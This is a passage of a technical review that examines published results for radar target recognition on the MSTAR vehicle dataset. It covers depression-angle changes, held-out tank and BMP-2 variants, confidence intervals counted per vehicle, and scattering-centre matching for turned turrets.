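At 30°, 16 of the 18 methods score between 96.8% and 99.6%. At 45°, 15 of them score between 69% and 78%. The survey's text gives averages of 98.15% and 76.32%, but its own rows average 96.4% and 73.2%. Without the SIFT method, which scores far lower than the others, the averages are 98.1% and 75.4%, still slightly below the survey's figures. The medians, which depend less on that method, are 98.7% and 74.4%. On the chip counts above, the median method gets about 11 of 863 chips wrong at 30° and about 233 of 909 at 45°. The worst result at 45° is barely better than the 33% expected from guessing among three types.

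A good score at 30° does not imply a good one at 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's own method, which combines a convolutional network with sparse representation, has the best score at 30° and the third worst at 45°. Low-rank factorisation is second worst at 30° and third best at 45°. But the order in the middle of the table means little, because with 909 chips the 95% interval around a score of 74% is about ±2.8 points.

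Combining several images of the vehicle does not solve the problem either. The method that combines six views scored only 71.4% at 45°. The views come from different azimuths but share the unfamiliar depression angle, so they all have the same layover and foreshortening.

### Why accuracy falls at 45° and hardly at all at 30°

Shadow length alone cannot easily explain the fall in scores, although the shadow changes more than anything else in the image. The two-metre point's shadow loses 16 cells between 17° and 45°, but 11 of them are gone by 30°, where the median method still scores 98.7%. Layover and foreshortening fit the scores better, because half of the layover shift and nearly two thirds of the foreshortening occur between 30° and 45°.

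Foreshortening can also make one type resemble another. A 7 m vehicle pointing at the radar appears 4.9 m long at 45°, the same as a 5.2 m vehicle at 17°. A recogniser that relies on length and was trained only at 17° would therefore classify the 7 m vehicle as a shorter one. The error mostly affects vehicles pointing towards or away from the radar, since foreshortening does not change lengths across the line of sight.

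Accuracy can also stay high while the images change considerably. A classifier picks the best match among three types, so a chip can become very different from its training examples before another type matches it better. Once many chips are close to that point, a further change in angle causes many errors at once. Both the gradual changes in geometry and this threshold effect probably contribute to the errors, but scores at two test angles are not enough to measure how much each contributes.

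The decline looks more gradual on ATRNet-STAR, a newer public dataset of civilian vehicle images, where Shaya found accuracies of 57%, 39% and 26% at 15°, 30° and 45° from the nearest training angle. Shaya suggested that shadow length, layover and changes in the dominant scattering centres make transfer worse between some pairs of angles than others, but did not test this. One test would be to blank out the shadow in every MSTAR chip, retrain the recogniser and see how much of the gap in accuracy between 30° and 45° remains.

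Chip size may matter as well. The four methods in the table that use 64-pixel chips score between 75.8% and 77.8% at 45°, which is better than ten of the twelve that use 128-pixel chips. A small chip contains less of the surrounding ground and cuts off the end of a long shadow, so a recogniser is less likely to learn features that will change. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf conclude that various chip sizes can perform equally well. The results of the best two methods support this conclusion, since one uses 80-pixel chips and the other 128-pixel chips. The 64-pixel methods differ from the rest in other ways, so testing one method at several chip sizes would be better evidence.

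### Sparse representation and scattering centres

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf argue that sparse representation suits this test and scattering-centre matching does not. They think that building the dictionary of training examples smooths out the local details that change with depression angle. They attribute the weakness of sparse methods on the larger standard test to the same loss of detail, but detail that helps to recognise a vehicle at a familiar angle can cause errors at an unfamiliar one.

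Their case against scattering centres also makes physical sense. The usual model gives each centre a position $(x_i, y_i)$ in the image but no height, so a recogniser trained on a vehicle only at 17° cannot calculate where a centre will appear at 45°. It pairs each centre with the nearest match instead, but a centre two metres up has moved by nearly three cells relative to one on the ground, so it may pair the wrong points. Some of the centres present at 17° will also have disappeared.

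The results do not support the ranking. Ten of the 18 methods use sparse representation without scattering centres or a network. They average 71.6% at 45°, or 75.5% without the SIFT method. Excluding the group's best method as well, which reaches 91.7%, lowers the average to 73.5%, close to the median of the whole table. The three methods that use scattering centres in some way average 76.7%. Smoothing would presumably help all ten sparse methods, yet only one does much better than the rest.

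A more likely explanation is that the best method learns a separate dictionary of features that all types share, such as the strong reflections from flat surfaces, so that these features count for less when it compares types. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf attribute its score to this "hybrid-structured synthesis". These reflections are also among the features that depend most on angle, so giving them less weight could help at 45° as well.

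None of the three scattering-centre methods in the table relies on scattering centres alone. The one that scored 83.4%, the second-best result, tries sparse representation first and matches scattering centres only when the answer is doubtful. Another uses scattering centres to make extra training chips for a convolutional network, and the third combines them with the intensity of the whole image. The table therefore cannot show how badly scattering centres would do on their own, but it does show that including them need not hurt performance. Elsewhere in the survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe scattering-centre methods as robust only on extended tests, which is hard to reconcile with calling them unsuitable for this one.

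Only two of the 18 methods in the table use a convolutional network, and both combine it with another technique. The table is therefore weak evidence of how the leading methods on the standard test would perform at 45°.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe work by Wagner that tried to prepare a network for a new depression angle by rotating, stretching and warping its training chips. Stretching can reproduce foreshortening, which shrinks everything along the line of sight by the same factor. It cannot reproduce layover, which shifts each part of the vehicle by an amount that depends on its height, or add echoes from surfaces that were dark at 17°. A three-dimensional model of the vehicle, as in the model-based recognisers that Keydel and colleagues favoured, includes these heights.

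### Which vehicles are confused

A recogniser with 74% accuracy on three types could be labelling 74% of each type correctly, or 99% of two types and only 25% of the third. A confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true type that received each label, would show which is the case, but the survey's table has only overall accuracies.

At 30° there can be too few errors to show much of a pattern. *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (2023) gives results by vehicle for five settings of the four-type test. Each setting has at most two misclassified chips for the BRDM-2 (99.30% to 100% accuracy) and between one and four for the 2S1 (98.61% to 99.65%). The 2S1 does worse in four settings and equally well in the fifth, but the difference is only a few chips.

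### Newer results with a second difficulty

Fu and colleagues tested their method with deliberately wrong labels in the training set, to imitate human labelling errors. Their recogniser combines a convolutional network with a second network that connects neighbouring scattering centres. They compared it with other methods, including a standard network trained in the usual way, on the four-type test at 30°.

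| Share of training labels changed | Standard network, 30° | Fu and colleagues' method, 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.37% | 99.74% |
| 40% | 88.20% | 98.87% |
| 60% | 54.75% | 92.43% |
| 80% | 36.36% | 71.57% |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the new method misidentified only about three of 1,151 chips. The T-72 was the same tank in training and testing, so a method of this kind has little room to improve on the 30° test. On the three-type test, Fu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to decline as the depression angle moved further from 17°, and that it declined more when more labels were wrong. They describe scattering centres as robust to changes in azimuth, resolution and noise, but do not mention depression angle.

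The 30° test becomes much harder when the training chips are simulated. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025) trained one convolutional network 50 times, changing only the random starting values. The training set was 806 simulated images of ten vehicle types at depression angles of 13.5° to 16.5°, with heavy random noise added. On measured MSTAR chips at similar angles (13.5° to 17.5°), the networks averaged 78.9% accuracy. On 114 measured chips of two of the types at about 30°, they averaged 53.9%, and individual networks ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%.

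The higher angle is the likely cause of the further 25-point drop, because the change from simulated to measured images affects both test sets. However, the 30° set is small and has only two of the ten types. Methods trained on measured chips typically lose only a point or two between the standard test and 30°. Their high scores at 30° therefore seem to depend on measured training images of the same vehicles, and may not carry over to a recogniser trained on simulated images.

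Rainey and colleagues examined four of the 50 networks more closely. They picked the four to cover the range of scores on measured chips at 17°, the same chips they had used to choose how much noise to add in training.

| Network | Measured chips at 17° | Measured chips at about 30° |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 26.3% |
| B | 81% | 67.5% |
| C | 82% | 44.7% |
| D | 91% | 80.7% |

Networks B and C are practically equal at 17° but 23 points apart at 30°. A developer with only the 17° scores could not have known which to choose.

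The same team also tried to detect the problem without knowing the correct labels. They measured how far the network's internal description of each test chip lay from those of the training images, and flagged the chip as an outlier if the distance was unusually large. When they measured the distance to the nearest training image, the method flagged between 82% and 96% of the 30° chips, depending on the network. It detected that the images were unusual, but not whether the network's answers were wrong. Of the four networks, Network D had both the most outliers and the highest accuracy, and across all 50 networks the correlation between accuracy and the share of chips not flagged was 0.02.

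## Different vehicles of the same type: configuration and version variants

The standard test, and the three-type test at 30° and 45°, use only vehicles that the recogniser has trained on. Variant tests hold some vehicles back from training. The recogniser usually trains on one T-72 tank, one BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and one vehicle each of two other types, and is then tested on T-72s and BMP-2s it has not seen. Good networks identify most of these vehicles nearly as accurately as the ones in training. Some do much worse on a single vehicle, though, and the public data contain too few vehicles to show how often that would happen.

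### Why two T-72s look different to a radar

Adding a part to a tank adds scattering centres. A fuel drum is a metal cylinder, so one mounted across the rear should return a strong echo when the radar is behind the tank. If the drum sticks out by 60 cm, it also makes the tank two resolution cells longer. Removing a part can also add scattering centres. Without its side skirts, a tank exposes its wheels and tracks, which have many small corners that return echoes. Model versions may differ in larger surfaces, such as the armour or the turret.

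Wear and damage matter too, since a dent 8 mm deep is enough to make two echoes cancel. Bending a flat mudguard one metre long so that its end moves by 17 mm tilts it by about 1°, which changes the azimuth of its strongest reflection.

These changes need not affect most of the image. Bhanu and Jones (1999), in *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, compared scattering centres across configuration variants. They found positions that agreed within one pixel and strengths that agreed within about ten per cent, and built a recogniser that relies on this stability.

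In an early experiment, Novak and colleagues measured the effect of particular parts using three T-72s from the 1995 collection. The second carried fuel drums on its rear, and the third lacked side skirts. They built 72 reference templates, one for every 5° of azimuth, for each of ten vehicles, including the first T-72, one BMP-2 and one M2, an American infantry fighting vehicle. Their classifier labeled a vehicle "unknown" if no template matched well. They tested it at a resolution of 0.3 m on vehicles for which it had no templates.

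| Held-out vehicle | Chips | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMP-2, second | 255 | 251 | 3 | 1 |
| BMP-2, third | 256 | 251 | 2 | 3 |
| M2, second | 255 | 251 | 4 | 0 |
| M2, third | 255 | 252 | 3 | 0 |
| T-72, second (fuel drums) | 255 | 216 | 39 | 0 |
| T-72, third (no skirts) | 251 | 247 | 4 | 0 |

Five of the six vehicles scored between 98% and 99%, and the tank with the drums scored 85%. The drums are the obvious explanation, but only one tank had them, so something else about it could have contributed. Missing skirts made almost no difference. When Novak and colleagues sharpened the images in software to a resolution of about 0.15 m, the score for the tank with the drums rose to 91% (232 of 255 chips), still the lowest of the six.

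All 39 failures on that tank were "unknown" answers. Most later tests on MSTAR do not allow this answer, so the recogniser has to pick a type for every chip. In such a test, it would probably have labelled many of the 39 chips as T-72, and the effect of the drums would not have shown in the score.

### Configuration, version and the individual vehicle

A configuration variant has parts added or removed, while a version variant is built to a different model version. Two tanks of the same version and configuration can still differ through wear, repairs and damage. The MSTAR programme made a similar distinction. *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit* (Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues, 1999) lists "configuration state" and "strong intra-class variations" as separate difficulties.

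Later papers use the terms "configuration variant" and "version variant" inconsistently. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR*, use one group of seven vehicles as configuration variants and another group of five as version variants. Fu and colleagues call the same seven vehicles version variants. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* uses the same group of five but calls the test one of target configuration. All three papers identify the vehicles only by serial number and do not describe how they differ, so they do not show which name is right. The number of vehicles is a safer way to tell the two tests apart.

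| Set | Vehicles (chips) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 17° | BMP-2 9563 (233), BRDM-2 E71 (298), BTR-70 C71 (233), T-72 132 (232) | 996 |
| Seven-vehicle test, 15° and 17° | BMP-2 9566 (428) and C21 (429); T-72 812 (426), A04 (573), A05 (573), A07 (573) and A10 (567) | 3,569 |
| Five-vehicle test, 15° and 17° | T-72 S7 (419), A32 (572), A62 (573), A63 (573) and A64 (573) | 2,710 |

Together the two tests use all the T-72s and both BMP-2s in the public release that are not used for training. The training set varies slightly between papers. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* trains on BMP-2 C21 instead of 9563. Wang and colleagues list 256 chips for the BRDM-2, which may be a mistake, since 256 is the usual figure for the BTR-60.

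Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe a third protocol, also called version variants. The recogniser trains on BMP-2 9563, T-72 132, the BTR-60 and the T-62. The test, at 15° only, uses BMP-2s 9566 and C21, T-72s 812 and S7, and the same BTR-60 and T-62 as in training. (Their list wrongly gives 812 as a BMP-2.) By their chip counts, 468 of the 1,246 test chips show vehicles used in training. A recogniser that got all of those right and only 90% of the others would score 93.8%, so this protocol makes recognition of new vehicles look better than it is. Its advantage is that it includes the T-62, the only tank in the public data besides the T-72. The seven-vehicle and five-vehicle tests leave out the T-62, so a recogniser never has to distinguish it from an unfamiliar T-72.

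### Two factors that change together

Both main tests mix chips from two depression angles. In the seven-vehicle test, Fu and colleagues count 1,889 chips at 17°, the training angle, where only the vehicle is new, and 1,680 at 15°, where the angle is new too. Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues and *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* all pool the two angles into one score for each vehicle. Separate scores would isolate the effect of the vehicle and require no new experiment. Pooling probably does little harm, since good methods misclassify only about one chip in a hundred when the angle changes by two degrees and the vehicle stays the same.

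Wang and colleagues also ran the four-type test with a larger change of angle, to 30°, using T-72 132 for training and A64 for testing. Their network classified 88.2% of the A64 chips correctly and mistook the other 34 for a 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer. It made no mistakes on the same tank at the familiar angles of 15° and 17° in the five-vehicle test, and it scored 93% to 99% at 30° on vehicles it had trained on. Changing both the tank and the angle may therefore reduce accuracy more than either change alone. But the 2S1 is not among the possible answers in the five-vehicle test, which could also explain the better A64 result there.

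### Results on the seven-vehicle test

Wang and colleagues trained a single network to identify the vehicle and mark its outline. They drew the outlines of vehicle and shadow by hand, and expanded the training set to 2,700 chips of each type by taking random 88 × 88-pixel crops. They report 98.36% accuracy on the seven vehicles.

Fu and colleagues published results for the same vehicles in 2025, but they had deliberately changed 30% of the training labels. The table compares their method with a standard convolutional network.

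| Vehicle | Multi-task network, correct labels | Standard network, 30% wrong labels | Fu and colleagues' method, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMP-2 9566 | 93.9% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| BMP-2 C21 | 96.0% | 49.0% | 65.7% |
| T-72 812 | 99.1% | 58.2% | 75.1% |
| T-72 A04 | 99.7% | 50.8% | 80.8% |
| T-72 A05 | 100% | 59.3% | 87.1% |
| T-72 A07 | 99.8% | 55.8% | 89.0% |
| T-72 A10 | 100% | 60.8% | 86.8% |
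| **All chips** | **98.6%** | **58.2%** | **81.6%** |

(Wang and colleagues print 96.93% for BMP-2 9566, but the shares in that row then add up to 103%. A value of 93.93% fits both the row and their average.)

Wang and colleagues' figure of 98.36% is the unweighted average of the scores for seven vehicles, five of them T-72s. The network made 50 mistakes, 43 of them on the two BMP-2s. It scored 99.7% on the T-72 chips and 95.0% on the BMP-2 chips. In the same paper's standard test, the network made no mistakes on the BMP-2 it had trained on. That test has ten types and a different training set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the network's accuracy drops by about five points on a BMP-2 it has not trained on and hardly at all on a new T-72.

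The network misclassified 43 BMP-2 chips, 31 of them as T-72s, but misclassified only two T-72 chips as BMP-2s. It appears to be biased towards the T-72 label in ambiguous cases, which raises its T-72 scores at the expense of its BMP-2 scores. The five-vehicle test cannot reveal this bias because all its chips show T-72s, so a program that labelled every image "T-72" would score 100%.

Wrong training labels reduce accuracy far more when the test vehicles are new to the recogniser. Fu and colleagues' method still scored 98.1% on the standard test with 40% of the labels wrong, but 81.6% on the seven new vehicles with fewer wrong labels. The standard network showed a similar gap, scoring 77.9% on the standard test with 40% wrong labels and 58.2% on the new vehicles with 30%. A recogniser can apparently tolerate a poor training set only when it has seen the same vehicle from almost the same direction.

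### Results on the five-vehicle test

Researchers have tested several quite different methods on five T-72s. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* compares five methods that do not use deep networks, and its own graph-based method does best. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* starts from VGG16, a convolutional network designed for photographs, and adds a second network that learns to give less weight to features from the ground around the vehicle.

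| T-72 | Graph-based method | VGG16 | VGG16 with debiasing | Multi-task network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S7 | 88% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 98.3% |
| A32 | 89% | 88.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| A62 | 87% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| A63 | 81% | 94.9% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| A64 | 79% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 100% |
| **All chips** | **85%** | **90.9%** | **94.0%** | **99.3%** |

The hardest vehicle to recognise varies between recognisers, evidently because they have learned to use different features. In *Discriminative models*, all five methods did worst on the tanks A63 and A64, scoring between 68% and 81%, and scored 81% to 89% on the other three. Both versions of VGG16 did worst on S7. The older scores for S7 are probably too high, because the work that reports them lists S7 among its training vehicles. It also prints the label S7 twice; the second row is presumably A32. The order of the two BMP-2s in the seven-vehicle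 test changes as well. C21 was much harder than the other BMP-2 for Fu and colleagues, but slightly easier for Wang and colleagues.

This is hard to predict from the standard test. With debiasing, VGG16 scored 98.6% on that test, half a point below the multi-task network's 99.1%, but the two are 18 points apart on tank S7.

### The ground under the new tanks

Part of the difficulty may come from the ground the tanks stood on. Novak and colleagues' picture of the vehicles in the 1995 collection, in Alabama, shows three T-72s and no BRDM-2. The public chips come from only two collections, so the other eight T-72s and the BRDM-2 were probably at the second site, in Florida. The chip counts also suggest this. The T-72s whose serial numbers begin with A have up to 299 chips at 17° and 274 at 15°, similar to the BRDM-2 and 2S1. T-72s 132, 812 and S7 have about 230 and 195, similar to the BMP-2s.

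If so, a recogniser is trained on the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70 against Alabama ground and the BRDM-2 against Florida ground, then tested on T-72s in Florida. Any use of the ground will bias it towards "BRDM-2". Fu and colleagues' method mislabelled 4.5% of the chips of A04, A05, A07 and A10 as BRDM-2, but only 0.5% of the chips of 812. For their standard network, the shares were 13.1% and 7.7%. The debiasing results are also consistent with this. The four A-series tanks gained between 1.7 and 7.5 points, and A32 gained the most. S7 gained only 0.5, so its errors may come from the tank itself.

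This is suggestive at best, because 812 is only one tank. Fu and colleagues' method also misclassified 4.2% of the BMP-2 C21 chips as BRDM-2, although C21 belongs to the Alabama group. A recogniser can also avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues' network labelled only two of the 4,577 A-series chips as BRDM-2, perhaps because its random crops removed much of the ground and varied the rest. Wise and colleagues treated the two collections as equivalent, which is probably wrong for some recognisers.

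### How an average hides one tank

With debiasing, VGG16 correctly classifies 94.0% of the test chips across all five tanks, but it gets 80.2% right for S7 and 96.6% for chips from the other four. S7 accounts for 15% of the test chips and 83 of the 162 mistakes.

A high average accuracy can hide complete failure on one tank. A recogniser that named every chip of A32, A62, A63 and A64 correctly but got every chip of S7 wrong would have 2,291 correct answers out of 2,710, or 84.5%. The graph-based method has almost the same score over all chips, 85%, but it scores at least 79% on each of the five tanks.

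An overall gain can also hide a lack of improvement on the worst-recognized tank. Debiasing raised the overall score by 3.1 points by correcting a net 84 chips. Of these, 43 were of A32 and only two were of S7, the worst-recognized tank, so the score for S7 barely changed.

### Counting vehicles instead of chips

For a score of 94.0% on 2,710 chips, the interval used for the standard test is ±0.9 points, but it covers only further images of the same five tanks. For a tank that nobody has photographed yet, the evidence consists of five tanks, and the standard error of their average accuracy is

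$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{km}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of vehicles, $m$ the number of chips per vehicle, $\sigma_v$ the spread in true accuracy between vehicles, and $\sigma_c$ the chip-to-chip variation within a vehicle. Adding more chips per vehicle shrinks only the second term. For VGG16 with debiasing, the standard error is 3.29 points, and unlimited chips of the same five tanks would reduce it only to 3.26.

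The usual 95% interval for a small sample is

$$\bar{x}\pm t_{k-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the vehicle scores, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For VGG16 with debiasing, $\bar{x}$ is 93.3%, $s$ is 7.4 points and $t_4$ is 2.78, so the interval is ±9.1 points. The table compares this with two results for Wang and colleagues' network, one on all ten new T-72s from the two tests and the other on the two new BMP-2s.

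| Recogniser and vehicles | Average over vehicles | 95% interval, counting chips | 95% interval, counting vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with debiasing, five T-72s | 93.3% | ±1.0 | ±9.1 |
| Multi-task network, ten T-72s | 99.5% | ±0.2 | ±0.5 |
| Multi-task network, two BMP-2s | 95.0% | ±1.5 | ±13.4 |

The ten T-72s all score above 98%, so the average for that type is fairly well established even when each tank counts only once. The scores of two BMP-2s give almost no information about how a third would score. In the first and last rows, the interval extends past 100%, which no score can exceed. The interval calculation assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread of scores, which is doubtful with only two vehicles or with one tank far below the other four.

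Suppose a sixth T-72 comes from the same population as the five in the test. Before anyone tests them, each of the six is equally likely to score the lowest, so the sixth has a one-in-six chance, or about 17%, of scoring below the other five. For VGG16 with debiasing, the lowest of those five scores is S7's 80.2%. Reducing the chance of a new worst case to 5% would take 19 held-out tanks, but the public release has ten.

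High scores on every tested vehicle also do not rule out low scores on others. Wang and colleagues' network scored at least 90% on each of the ten T-72s. But if it would score below 90% on 26% of all T-72s, a random sample of ten would still include none of those about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a share that high at the usual 95% level. For the BMP-2, with two vehicles, the corresponding share is 78%.

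The same reasoning applies to comparisons between methods. Debiasing raised the average over the five tanks by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of −0.4 to +6.3 when each vehicle counts as one observation. Results improved on all five tanks, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if debiasing made no difference. Debiasing probably helps on new T-72s, but these data don't establish by how much.

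These calculations also somewhat overstate what the tests show, because they treat the tanks as a random sample. The programme used the vehicles it could get, and several may share a history or a model version. If so, ten tanks provide less information than ten independent ones would. The tests also cover only two of the ten types.

The training vehicle is also a sample of one. Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues and *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* all train on T-72 132. New tanks will look easier to recognise if that tank is typical than if it is unusual. With eleven T-72s and three BMP-2s, there are 33 possible training pairs with one of each. Training a recogniser on each pair and testing it on the remaining vehicles would show how much the scores depend on the choice of training vehicles, and would require only computing time.

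## Turned turrets and hidden parts: articulation and occlusion

A recogniser may fail to recognise the exact vehicle it was trained on if the crew has turned the turret (articulation) or parked behind a wall (occlusion). The public MSTAR data include a few hundred measured chips for articulation, but nearly all the occlusion results on MSTAR come from edited images.

### What changes when a turret turns

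When a turret turns by 45°, a point 1 m from its axis moves 77 cm, or about two and a half resolution cells, and a gun muzzle 5 m from the axis moves nearly 13 cells. The hull's scattering centres stay in place while those on the turret move with it. Many of the turret's scattering centres fade because their surfaces no longer face the radar, and surfaces that previously returned little begin to produce echoes.

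When a vehicle's turret is turned, the hull and turret are at different azimuths relative to the radar. Training chips that cover the full circle include both views, but never in the same chip, so no stored image of the whole vehicle matches. The turret also hides a different part of the deck, and waves that bounce between turret and deck take new paths.

An open hatch has a smaller effect because a plate half a metre across covers only about two cells. An upright hatch, though, forms a corner with the roof and may add a bright spot.

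### The articulated vehicles in the public data

Wise and colleagues' inventory includes 743 articulated chips, and subtraction gives the number for each vehicle. The BRDM-2 has 1,415 chips in all, and the ordinary sets at 15°, 17°, 30° and 45° account for 1,162 of them, which leaves 253 articulated chips. The same calculation gives 237 for the ZSU-23-4 and none for the 2S1, so the remaining 253 must show the T-72, serial A64.

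*Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images* (Jones and Bhanu, 2001) uses the T-72 and the ZSU-23-4 at a depression angle of 30°. It gives the turret position as 315° counter-clockwise, which is the same as 45° clockwise. The test has 192 articulated chips, and most of the remaining articulated chips were probably taken at a depression angle of 45°. The paper describes these two vehicles as the only articulated ones available, although the chip counts suggest that the BRDM-2 was a third.

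For the T-72 and the ZSU-23-4, the test covers one turned turret position at one depression angle. A recogniser trained on the usual 17° chips would be tested at a new depression angle as well as on a turned turret. Jones and Bhanu avoided the change in angle by building their reference models from 30° chips of the same two vehicles with turrets pointing forward.

### How much of the pattern stays in place

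Before building a recogniser, Jones and Bhanu measured how many bright points stay put. They defined a scattering centre as a pixel brighter than its eight neighbours and kept the strongest 40 or 50 in each image. For $n$ such points, the percentage that stay in place is

$$L_n=\max_t\;\frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_{ij}(t),\,1\right)$$

Here $M_{ij}(t)$ is 1 if point $j$ of the articulated image matches point $i$ of the ordinary image after the whole articulated image is shifted by $t$, and 0 otherwise. The formula uses the shift that gives the most matches, because the vehicles in MSTAR chips do not line up exactly. The simulated images came from XPATCH, a program that computes radar echoes from CAD models, and needed no shift.

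| Vehicle | Part moved | Images | Same pixel | Within one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-80 tank | turret, 90° | simulated | 54% | |
| Scud missile launcher | missile raised | simulated | 54% | |
| T-72 tank | turret, 90° | simulated | 48% | |
| M1A1 tank | turret, 90° | simulated | 38% | |
| T-72, serial A64 | turret, 45° | measured | 17% | 58% |
| ZSU-23-4, serial D08 | turret, 45° | measured | 16% | 55% |

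The M1A1 keeps the fewest points because its turret is comparatively large. For all three simulated tanks, turning the turret by 60° instead of 90° changes the figure by at most two points, presumably because most turret points are already out of place at 60°.

Measured images preserve far fewer exact scattering-centre positions than simulated ones. The simulated images being compared have exactly the same azimuth, whereas two measured chips may differ slightly, and very few scattering centres persist through even 5° of rotation in either kind of image. Coarser resolution is not the main reason for the difference, since simulated images at one foot gave results similar to those at six inches.

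The figures for matches within one pixel look more encouraging than they should, because some points would match by chance. If 40 points fell at random in a region of 600 pixels, about 45% of a second random set would land within one pixel of a point in the first, and choosing the best shift would raise that share. Jones and Bhanu acknowledge that aligning images this way can produce some false matches, though they expect the effect to be slight.

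Brightness gives better evidence that many of the matches are real. The change in brightness between matched points had a standard deviation of 5.9% for the T-72 and 7.4% for the ZSU-23-4, against 10.4% and 11.4% for points that did not match. These percentages refer to a scaled logarithm of the echo's power:

$$S = 100 + 10\log_{10}(i^2+q^2)$$

where $i$ and $q$ are the two components of the stored radar signal. At $S=100$, a change of 9% is 9 decibels, or an eightfold change in power. Jones and Bhanu's finding that magnitudes stay within about ten per cent therefore allows much larger differences than it seems to. With a tolerance of one pixel in position and 9% in brightness, about half the points still match (53% for the T-72 and 48% for the ZSU-23-4).

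### Matching pairs of scattering centres

A recogniser that lines up whole vehicles by their outline or centre will misplace every part of the vehicle if the gun has moved. Jones and Bhanu instead compared distances between pairs of points, since two points on the hull stay the same distance apart however the turret turns.

1. For each vehicle and each degree of azimuth, find the strongest scattering centres in an ordinary chip. The best results came from 38.
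2. Take every pair of points and calculate how far apart they are in range and in cross-range. With 38 points there are 703 pairs.
3. Use those two distances as an address in a look-up table. At that address, store the vehicle type, the azimuth, the position of one point and the brightness of both.
4. Extract the same number of points from the test chip and look up every pair. Check the eight neighbouring addresses too, in case a point has moved by a pixel.
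5. Discard any entry that would require shifting the vehicle by more than five pixels or changing either point's brightness by more than 9%. Each remaining entry adds a vote for its vehicle, azimuth and shift. Pairs that are far apart count for more, because short distances occur by chance in many vehicles.
6. Add up the votes for neighbouring shifts and choose the vehicle and azimuth with the most. If the total is below a threshold, answer "unknown".

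The method needs no model of a turned turret. If $n$ points survive, they contribute

$$V=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

matching pairs. When 20 of 40 points survive, this is 190 of a possible 780. Points that have moved or newly appeared also produce votes, but these spread over many vehicles, azimuths and shifts, whereas the surviving pairs all support the same answer.

Bhanu, Jones and Ahn (1998), in *Recognizing articulated objects and object articulation in SAR images*, had already applied the idea to simulated vehicles and tried to determine the position of the moved part. Bhanu and Jones extended it to measured images a year later, including the configuration variants. Few others worked on these problems at the time. Bhanu is an author of all eight titles that mention articulation or occlusion in the SDMS bibliography's listings for authors from A to P.

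### Recognition with the turret turned

On simulated images, Jones and Bhanu used a simpler version that ignores brightness and requires exact positions. It chose among four vehicles, all modeled with the turret forward or the missile down.

| Simulated vehicle | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scud launcher, missile raised | 360 | 100% |
| T-80, turret at 60° and 90° | 720 | 100% |
| T-72, turret at 60° and 90° | 720 | 91.9% |
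| M1A1, turret at 60° and 90° | 720 | 84.0% |
| **All** | **2,520** | **93.1%** |

The M1A1 has the fewest points that stay in place and the lowest score. With the T-72's turret at 90°, most failures occurred at azimuths where few points had stayed in place. Some of the M1A1's correct answers came instead from its turret, which is large enough to supply many matching pairs of its own. These pairs vote for the turret's azimuth.

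On measured chips the full method made no mistakes when it had to choose between the T-72 and the ZSU-23-4, with any number of points from 14 to 40. Jones and Bhanu then added ordinary chips of the BRDM-2, for which the recogniser had no model. Without a threshold, it labelled every one a T-72. With a threshold of 2,100 votes, it gave these answers:

| Test vehicle | "T-72" | "ZSU-23-4" | "Unknown" |
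|---|---|---|---|
| T-72, turret turned | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| ZSU-23-4, turret turned | 0 | 92 | 2 |
| BRDM-2 | 32 | 0 | 222 |

It still took one BRDM-2 chip in eight for a tank.

This is good evidence that a turned turret leaves enough of the image intact to tell a tank from an anti-aircraft gun. It is much weaker evidence about recognising articulated vehicles in general, because random guessing between two classes would score 50% and the reference models come from the same two physical vehicles as the test chips. Jones and Bhanu also appear to have chosen the number of points and the threshold from results on those chips.

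They share Keydel and colleagues' doubts about stored templates, but they did not run a template matcher on the same 192 chips, so the experiment does not show that their method is better. Because there were only two vehicles to choose between, a template that matched the hull well might have been enough to tell them apart.

### The Cranfield scale models

Imaging turned turrets is much cheaper in a laboratory than from military aircraft. In *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR*, Balleri, Aouf and colleagues (2019) describe a dataset, hosted by Cranfield University, of radar images of T-64, T-72 and BMP-1 models between 1.5 and 1.7 m long. They rotated each model on a turntable in front of a stationary radar, which changes the viewing direction in the same way as flying around a vehicle. They varied the gun, the turret and the depression angle to produce 24 sequences. The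 dataset has 1,728 images. If the sequences are equally long, each has 72 images, which would be one for every 5° of azimuth.

The radar swept from 13 to 18 GHz, and each image combines echoes from 20° of rotation. The calculated resolution is about 3 cm in both range and cross-range, so a model is about 50 cells long, compared with about 23 for a seven-metre tank in MSTAR.

The images differ from MSTAR chips in more than scale. A quarter-scale model reproduces the echoes of a full-size metal vehicle only if the wavelength is also a quarter as long. If the models are roughly quarter-scale, a radar would need to work at about 38 GHz to match MSTAR's 9.6 GHz. Balleri and colleagues used lower frequencies, at which the models correspond to full-size vehicles imaged at a wavelength of nearly 8 cm. This is more than twice MSTAR's wavelength, so small fittings would contribute differently to the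 echoes.

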